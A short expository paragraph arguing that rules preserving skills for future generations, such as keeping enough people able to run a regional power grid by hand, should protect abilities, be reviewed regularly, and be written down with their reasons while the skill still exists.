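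A rule to preserve skills for future generations should protect an ability rather than a particular training programme. It might require every region to have enough people who can run its power grid by hand, and leave open how they learn. It would also need regular review, since a skill that matters today may not matter in fifty years. But if people have lost the skill by then, they may not understand what the rule protects. It is best to write the rule, and record the reasons for it, while enough people can still do the work.
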